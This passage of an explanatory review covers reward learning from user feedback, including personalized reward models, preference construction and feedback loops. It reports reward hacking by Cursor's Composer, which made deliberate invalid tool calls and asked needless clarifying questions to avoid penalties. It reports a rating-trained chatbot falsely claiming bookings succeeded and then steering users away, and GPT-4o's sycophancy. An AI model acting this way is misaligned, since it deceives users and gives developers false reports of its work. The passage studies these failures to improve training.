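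The 8-billion-parameter version had mixed results on standard benchmarks. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, where the best conventional reward model scored 95.1%. But it outscored the best conventional model, 69.7% to 62.8%, on a test in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong. If so, training on users' replies may help correct the preference for length that people show when they rate answers they don't have to rely on.

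The researchers also used the reward model to train a Llama model on 20,000 prompts. This raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. The gains depended on scoring new answers throughout training. When the reward model scored only a fixed set of answers written beforehand, the average was 58.6, hardly better than before training.

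### Training an agent while people use it

All these methods use old conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a personal AI agent while people are using it, as Cursor, the maker of a code editor, does with a commercial product. The system treats whatever happens after the agent acts as feedback, including the user's next message, a program's output or an error report. A separate language model, the judge, reads this feedback and extracts up to two things from it.

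The system scores the agent's action as +1, 0 or −1 by a majority of several votes. It also extracts a hint from the user's message if there is one. For example, a user who writes "you should have checked the file first" is saying both that the action was bad and how to improve it. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates how likely the agent would have been to choose each word of its answer. Training then teaches the agent to favour the words that the hint made more likely, even when the hint is absent.

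A vague or irrelevant hint can drastically change the agent's word probabilities and make training unstable. The system therefore collects several candidate hints and selects the one that least changes which words the agent is likely to produce. It also limits how far a hint can change the probability of any single word. It updates the agent in the background after every 16 samples, so the user doesn't have to wait.

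Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users who gave it school maths problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never mentioned their preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the user three times in a row.

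| Method | Separate agent for each user | One agent for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Scores only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Memory system (Mem0) | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Scores and hints worked better together, since nearly every message implies a score but few contain a hint. For a single user, training was no faster than writing the preferences into a memory, which is easier to inspect and undo. Training was faster only when the three users shared an agent and each benefited from what the others had taught it. Their preferences were also simple enough for a program to check. For example, the grading had to be at least 100 tokens long, and the comments had to include phrases such as "well done!" Users who wanted opposite things from the same kind of task would train a shared agent toward conflicting behavior.

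### Fitting a reward to one person

A separate reward model for each user would avoid this conflict, but one person provides far too little data to train a large neural network. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Reward Feature Model. As in the robot experiments, the reward is a weighted sum of features, but here a language model calculates the features from the request and the answer. Many people's choices determine the features, so each person's own choices only have to determine the weights.

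In the first stage, training adjusts the features and every rater's weights together to predict the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Developers need to know which choices came from the same rater, but raters can remain anonymous and don't have to explain their choices. In the second stage, the features stay frozen, and a new user's answers to a few dozen preference queries determine that user's weights.

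Suppose training has produced two features, one that measures how concise an answer is and one that measures how well it uses examples. Ana gives concision a weight of 3 and examples a weight of 1, while Ben does the reverse.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concision | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Examples | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ana's reward | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Ben's reward | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Reward with average weights | 2.2 | 2.2 |

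Ana has a 77% probability of preferring the short answer, and Ben has the same probability of preferring the long one. A reward model that used their average weights of 2 and 2 would score the two answers equally, which is wrong for both users.

If Ben is new, the learner can start his weights at zero. He chooses the long answer, which has 0.6 less concision and 0.6 more examples. The model had given this choice a probability of one half, so a gradient step of size 1 changes his weights by half the difference, to −0.3 for concision and 0.3 for examples. The negative weight wrongly implies that Ben dislikes concision, because the answer he chose happened to be long. Next, he sees two answers with equally good examples and picks the one that is more concise by 0.6. The model had given this choice a probability of 46%, so the weight on concision rises by 0.54 × 0.6, or about 0.33, to roughly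 0.03. The real method fits all the choices at once by logistic regression, a standard technique whose error has no false minimum where the search could get stuck.

### Why many raters matter more than many ratings

Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. Suppose m raters each make n comparisons, and the error on each comparison lies between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

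(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the variance of the error across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance across raters of each rater's average error. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters shrinks only the W term, but adding raters shrinks the whole limit towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

With invented values of 0.04 for W, 0.01 for B and 0.05 for δ, the limit is 0.27 if 10 raters make 100 comparisons each. It is still 0.27 if each of them makes a million comparisons. If 1,000 raters make one comparison each, the same total as in the first case, the limit falls to 0.02. This formula applies to a model chosen in advance. For a model fitted to the data, the limit also grows with the logarithm of a measure of how many different models the training could have produced.

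Experiments with conversation data also suggest that a dataset of a given size is more useful when it comes from more users. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10 users who supplied the same amount of data. Peng and colleagues trained better reward models when ten times as many users had contributed to a dataset of the same size.

To test the Reward Feature Model, Barreto and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset and invented raters for them. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as the length of an answer or its number of adverbs, so 8,192 different raters were possible. The model did not receive these properties and had to learn its own features. It then had to predict the choices of 500 other raters.

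After ten choices from a new person, the personalized reward model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices correctly. It adapted well with thirty choices and improved only slightly with more. An ordinary reward model was less accurate, and refitting its last layer to each person hardly helped. So the features must come from training that keeps each rater's choices separate, because pooling them loses the differences between raters. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the ten choices in their prompt, though both are now old models.

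The learned reward can influence answers without retraining the language model. In another test, two language models wrote up to 40 answers to each request, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest for the user. Its picks were better than the ordinary reward model's, and the gap grew with the number of answers.

These invented people suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of a few properties. A more realistic test used 18 existing reward models from two datasets, one at a time, as the new user, with 50 choices each. The Reward Feature Model matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. The researchers had removed the examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed, where personalisation can help little. Each of the 18 models also reflected the average taste of many people, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for an individual.

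The frozen features also limit what a new user can teach. If all the original raters liked both accuracy and politeness, their choices didn't train the model to separate the two, so there may be no weights that fit someone who wants accurate but blunt answers. More choices from that user won't help, just as more pushes didn't help the robot that had no feature for the tilt of a cup. The robot's user could demonstrate the missing feature by hand, but here the developer would have to add one, which the linear form makes fairly easy, or collect choices from raters who disagree about politeness.

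## What if people work out what they value while giving feedback?

Reward learning usually assumes that people already have a preference and that their feedback reflects it with some noise. Ana and Ben, the two users with opposite tastes in answers, fit this assumption because they had settled weights on concision and examples before anyone asked them to choose. But someone who has never thought about how a robot should treat its neighbours may have no view until a question forces them to form one, which psychologists call preference construction.

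### How the question changes the answer

Most reward models assume that users already have preferences and sometimes report them wrongly. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people facing important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices often form their preferences as they choose. He illustrates this with a borrowed story about baseball umpires, one of whom says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

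Some of the evidence comes from gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who considered pairs of bets such as these:

- Safe bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% still asked more for the long shot.

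Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. With non-cash prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%. After much effort, economists eliminated the effect in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person rating chatbot answers is unlikely to encounter any of these conditions.

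The form of the question can also change how people trade one feature against another. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. A second group filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. A learner with a linear reward would therefore put much more weight on lives saved if it learned from the first group than if it learned from the second. Collecting more answers of either kind would reduce the learner's uncertainty without showing which weight was right.

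People's answers may still be informative even if they work out their values while giving them. Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) points out that disciplines differ in what values they assume people have to report, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into the answers.

### Which answers are worth training on?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this psychology to RLHF. They argue that developers should find out whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

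| Kind of answer | Example or sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view but answers anyway | The same greeting from a chatbot gets 10, 50 and 100 from one person | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference: the answer depends on what comes to mind | The same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model gets 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
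| Measurement artefact: the task or a misreading produces the answer | A reply that merely repeats the prompt gets 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer stays similar over time and across wordings | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

The distinction matters especially for personalised reward models. If two people disagree because neither has a view, fitting a separate reward to each only reproduces the noise. If they disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting, the developer should clarify the question. Asking it again won't reveal the ambiguity, because each person may apply their own meaning consistently.

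Existing models can already represent some unstable answers. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But the person could also have picked A that often because it usually appeared first, and a reward model should not learn to favour an answer for its position.

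To see how often answers change, the researchers looked for people in PRISM, a public dataset, who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each category is among all ratings. The researchers distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gave people anything to have a view about, so their finding that trivial content produced only non-attitudes follows partly from the definitions.

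A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. A person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Less consistent raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

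So the inconsistency did not average out. But a strict rater who gives nearly everything 100 looks consistent whether or not they have thought about it, so removing inconsistent raters may partly mean removing lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They suggest that developers start by repeating a small share of the questions, which adds little work.

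Developers who rely on their usual accuracy figures are unlikely to notice the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after reversing some of the preference labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly eliminated the difference in score between good and bad answers, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. People are also least likely to have a settled view on the closest pairs.

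Even careful people sometimes change their answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved difficult trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports similar rates of about 10–18% for controversial cases that people judged ten times in two weeks.

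Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but choices alone don't show the cause. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered or that they were bored.

### Criteria that change during grading

People who write down their criteria first also revise them once they start judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine industry practitioners a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. The model had to extract names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some before they could work out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift".

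Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, which a consistency check would have counted in their favour.

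The two people who relaxed their rule may have realised that it was too strict for the task, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among experts and lay users, and asks how much of the change was genuine and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. In either case, the first and last labels in a fixed dataset may follow different standards, and a reward model trained on all of them will learn a mixture of standards that nobody held.

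Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, let users edit the standards directly. A user writes a rubric, which is a table of criteria with a weight for each and a description of every performance level. A language model, GPT-4.1, then decides which level a piece of writing reaches on each criterion. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the score is

(25×3 + 20×2 + 30×3 + 25×3) / 5 = 56 out of 100.

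This is a linear reward like the ones in the robot experiments, except that the user writes the features and weights and a language model measures the features. Users can ask why a text reached a certain level, why it didn't reach a higher one, and what changes would get it there. They can ask the same questions about the rubric, which iRULER grades against a rubric for rubrics.

In one experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch. Rubrics written with iRULER averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for those by people who saw scores on a rubric without explanations and 78.4 for those by people who received an overall score and general comments. A language model scored the rubrics against the same rubric for rubrics that iRULER had shown its users. The result is good evidence that iRULER helps people write rubrics with clear criteria and distinct levels, but weak evidence that the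 rubrics express what their writers value. People who used iRULER did not report a significantly greater sense of control, either in this experiment or in a separate one where 48 people revised essays using a rubric the researchers supplied.

Only six people tried the full cycle of writing a rubric, applying it and revising it. They revised their rubrics about twice on average. One noticed that the criterion for organisation was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

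### Teaching people enough to have a preference

A rubric is hard to write for someone who doesn't know what there is to care about. A person buying their first hiking boots can name a price and a size, but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects the terrain they can safely walk on. Asking them how deep they want it is no help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, model this situation with COPREF, which sorts features by what a person needs before they can form a preference:

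- For search features, such as price, a question is enough.
- For experience features, the person has to see examples and react to them.
- For credence features, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, the person needs an explanation.

The researchers tested the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of the ten features, but people differed in which features they found hard. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any non-blank answer as a preference, so some of these may have been what Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes.

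Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a hidden target item but starts out aware of only a few of their preferences. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, so it can recommend the target and still fail if the shopper doesn't recognise it.

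Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when the shopper had to form them during the conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories. They asked many questions and showed many items, but never volunteered explanations of technical features. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones from the catalogue raised its success rate from 36% to 46%, so the agents failed partly because they told shoppers too little. Newer models may do better.

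The benchmark simplifies preference construction by having the shopper always form preferences that match the target item, whatever the agent does. An agent can therefore fail to help the shopper, but it can't talk them into wanting something else.

### Turning a conversation into a reward model

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use examples and suggestions to help real people form preferences, then learn a reward from the conversation. Their method, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), starts with a value that the user names, such as respectfulness:

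1. The program groups recorded behaviours by similarity and shows the user a typical one from each group, so that the examples vary.
2. The user criticises each example, saying whether it is respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others they could consider.
4. The user explains why each of these does or doesn't matter. If this changes their definition, they return to the examples.
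5. The language model judges a new set of behaviours, and the program asks the user about the one with the most uncertain verdict.

The measure of uncertainty in the last step is

1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

If the language model gives one behaviour a 90% chance of being respectful and another a 55% chance, their uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.9, so the program asks about the second.

The conversation then becomes the reward model's context. To score a new behaviour, the language model reads the whole dialogue and a text description of the behaviour, then predicts whether this user would call it respectful. The language model itself doesn't change, as with a chatbot's memory, but its output is a reward that could train a policy. Querying a language model throughout training is expensive, so Blair and colleagues suggest that it could instead write the reward as a program, which would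 be somewhat less flexible.

They tested IRDA with GPT-3.5 in two studies. In the first, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples behaved respectfully towards three others, each of whom owned part of the orchard. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. After the conversation, everyone labelled 50 more cases. The researchers tested the reward models on 20 of these and used up to 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

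| Reward model | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. The second column shows ordinary accuracy. Reflection helped in both studies, but the evidence is much stronger in the first study (p = 0.002) than in the second (p = 0.05), where the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

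The networks did worse than IRDA at judging respect and much better at judging dilemmas. Blair and colleagues point out that people agreed more about the dilemmas. In the first study, participants used 12 features between them to judge respect, some relying on one and others on seven, and only one pair used the same set. This disagreement explains why pooling everyone's labels failed for respect, but not the difference between the individual networks, which were each trained on only one person's labels.

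A more likely reason is that the networks received different kinds of input. For the dilemmas, the input was 26 numbers describing each case, so the network only had to learn how much each number counted. For the orchard, the input encoded movements on the grid, and the network had to learn to recognize concepts such as trespassing from those movements. When the researchers gave individual networks pictures of the dilemmas instead of the 26 numbers, accuracy fell from 79% to 67%. Conversation therefore seems most useful when nobody has supplied good features, because people can name them in words.

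The conversation needed only four examples in the first study and six in the second, but it took about 16 and 18 minutes. At the rate people labelled the 50 cases, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. For the dilemmas, plain labelling was therefore faster and more accurate, though people may have labelled faster because they had already talked the matter through.

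### Clarification or steering?

Seven of the 21 people in the orchard study revised their definition of respect and went through the examples again. In interviews, five said the language model's alternatives had led them to reconsider. Blair and colleagues see this as the benefit of reflection. A person who has thought only about trespassing may recognise, once somebody mentions it, that clearing up rubbish also matters to them. People could reject the suggestions, and at least one kept their original view.

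But the accuracy figures would look the same if the language model had persuaded people to adopt its idea of respect, because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. If the model suggested that rubbish mattered and a participant agreed, the participant would label the cases accordingly, and a model with access to the conversation would predict those labels well. IRDA's advantage over the version without reflection could come from learning people's values more accurately, from influencing those values, or from both.

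A participant's own explanation can't settle the question, because people readily give reasons for choices they never made. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected and presented it as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time. One person who had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus was shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. IRDA doesn't deceive its users, and they can see that they are responding to a guess, so they may be more likely to object. Still, if someone agreed with the language model's guess about which features they had relied on, and justified it fluently, that would be poor evidence that the guess was right.

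If people form a preference by answering, then every choice of examples and wording has some influence on it, including the choice to suggest nothing, so leaving their preferences untouched is not a realistic standard. Slovic quotes earlier work he did with two colleagues, which compares people who elicit values to architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who explain treatments help to construct their patients' preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

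Researchers could test for domination by randomly varying which suggestions people see, or the order they see them in. If final definitions mostly followed whichever suggestion came first, that would point to steering. If people with different starting suggestions kept the ones that fitted their earlier criticisms and rejected the rest, clarification would be more plausible. Researchers could also have the language model make some deliberately wrong guesses, to measure how often people accept a feature they had never used.

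Such a study would need labels from both before and after the conversation, whereas Blair and colleagues collected them only afterwards. It would also need a comparison group that labelled the cases twice without suggestions, since the kidney studies show that people change some of their answers anyway.

A later follow-up would help, but a lasting change is not necessarily a clarification. Wu cites experiments in which people later preferred faces they had been tricked into thinking they had chosen, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. A better follow-up would show participants their old and new definitions side by side, applied to cases where the two disagree, and explain where the suggestions came from. People who had learned something about their own values should still choose the new definition. This would be a more demanding test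 than checking how well the system predicts their next label, because a system can also predict well by making people more predictable.

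## What happens when a system shapes the feedback it learns from?

Users can correct only what a system does, so the system always influences the feedback it learns from. The feedback loop becomes distorted when this influence lets errors persist or grow.

The system can affect which feedback the developer records, for example if failed sessions never reach the training data. It can affect what users see, so that they approve of behaviour whose faults they can't see. It can also affect what users want, until they approve of something they would once have corrected.

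### Retraining a model on its users every five hours

Cursor trains Composer, the coding model in its editor, on how users respond to the model's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor uses real users because a company can copy the files and commands a coding model will encounter, but can't easily simulate the person giving the instructions. Cursor records how people respond to the current version, turns the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust the model. Automatic tests then check that the model hasn't become worse, and Cursor releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the feedback concerns the version Cursor is training.

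Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The measures of user behaviour also resemble the signals rewarded in training, so they could miss the same faults as the rewards.

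Composer found at least two such faults. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. The invalid call scores better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

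The other fault was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor does want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

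A model sometimes improves by doing less. Cursor had earlier used similar training for Tab, a model that suggests code, and reported 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they had as many opportunities to receive them, and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. But Composer's clarifying questions left work undone. A higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become more selective or is avoiding difficult work.

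Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that real users also make hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who need their work done will object, so developers can treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

Their own examples only partly support this. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have objected, but Cursor was discarding those examples. For the clarifying questions, Cursor credits monitoring rather than complaints. Any one question can look reasonable, and the pattern is visible only across many users. User reactions can expose a hack, but the developer has to keep them and also watch measures that the reward leaves out.

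Users also have to notice the fault. They will usually notice code that doesn't run but may miss a security hole for months. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge a complete result. A model would then probably gain less by avoiding the hard part of a task.

### What the user never sees

A robot can't safely try every movement in front of a user. If a safety filter removes the dangerous ones, the user compares only acceptable movements, and the reward model gets no evidence about the rest. Suppose a filter blocks any path that brings a knife within 30 cm of a person. The user may not mind whether the distance is 50 or 80 cm, so they choose between paths for other reasons, and the reward model learns that distance to the person doesn't matter. This does no harm while the filter works, but without the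 filter, a robot with the same reward might bring the knife far too close.

Merker and colleagues avoided the problem by showing their preference queries in simulation, where a dangerous movement can't hurt anyone. They say reward models calibrated on filtered behaviour give too much reward to things people reject, and cite Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*. That paper tested a slightly different case, reward models that had seen few real robot failures rather than models that had learned from filtered queries.

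Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested three reward models that score videos of robots. One had learned from expert demonstrations and altered copies of them, another had learned from automatically generated labels of progress, and the third was GPT-5 with instructions to judge the video. They compared the scores with people's judgements of real robots attempting the same tasks. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72–77% of the time. For using tools, they agreed with people only 52–62% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards, apparently because the task was still progressing.

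The researchers added examples of failure to GPT-5's prompt to see whether they would help. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and videos with a score for each moment raised it by about 10% even on the hardest. The researchers did not compare failures with successes, so some of the gain may have come from having any scored example in the prompt. Extending the finding to filtered queries is still reasonable, because a filter also deprives the reward model of failures.

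Tian, Wu and Bajcsy recommend that robotics groups use more simulation and stop discarding the failures that occur in routine work. Old failures also matter for interactive learning, because once a robot has learned to stay away from people, it no longer shows the user any near misses, and a reward model that trains only on recent comparisons could lose what it learned from earlier ones.

A system can also learn to hide failures from its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on the ratings of simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to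 give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but discouraged users from making them, which was harder to detect. The filter removed one way of getting a good rating but left the incentive to get one unchanged. Showing users the tool's error message would address the cause more directly, because they could then recognize an honest report and rate it accordingly.

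### When approval outweighs accuracy

Even users who see the whole answer may prefer one that flatters them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users even when this was inaccurate or against their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

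OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an accurate answer 0.3 more points than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 0.5 more. If the ratings carry a share p of the total weight, flattery wins when

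0.5p > 0.3(1 − p), which means p > 0.375.

The accurate answer scores 0.06 higher when ratings carry 30% of the weight, but the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher when they carry 40%. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so a small change in the weighting can eventually cause a large change in behaviour.

A model can become sycophantic even if nobody reduces the weight on accuracy. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and favours the accurate answer by 0.3 points, a new signal with a weight of 0.4 that favours flattery by 0.5 contributes only 0.2 points the other way, so it does no visible harm. Two such signals contribute 0.4 points, and the flattering answer scores higher. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the sycophancy in its model.

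OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Asking more users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem if user approval had contributed to it.

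Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' judgement. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user metrics look good. These remedies use evidence that doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer, but they require someone at the company to decide when users' approval is mistaken.

### Do people trust a model more when it agrees with them?

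In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how agreeable models affect their users. Across 11 language models, AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

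The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

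People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* reports that participants found both kinds of answer equally neutral. This is a difficult case for Cursor's argument, because users won't report a fault they mistake for good advice. A warmer or more neutral tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Neither did telling them the answer came from an AI, so labels and changes of style are unlikely to be enough.

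A developer who trained a model on these people's ratings would make it more agreeable, and its users would become surer of themselves and more trusting of it. Cheng and colleagues warn of such a loop, but they measured people after a single exchange and didn't retrain a model on the ratings. So it isn't clear how quickly the effect would grow or whether people would eventually tire of the flattery.

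### How much sycophancy comes from feedback?

Agreement is often the right response, which makes its causes hard to trace. If a user says something true and people prefer an answer that confirms it, that doesn't show that they prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before deciding whether agreement was a fault. They applied this test to human preferences, AI graders and information about the user.

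They first examined three sets of human preferences. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic's preference data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

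The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in two of the datasets it was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid claims about morality or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation. But Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on competing answers, showed a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, and it is the closest of the three datasets to ratings from ordinary chatbot users. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, showed a slight preference against such agreement.

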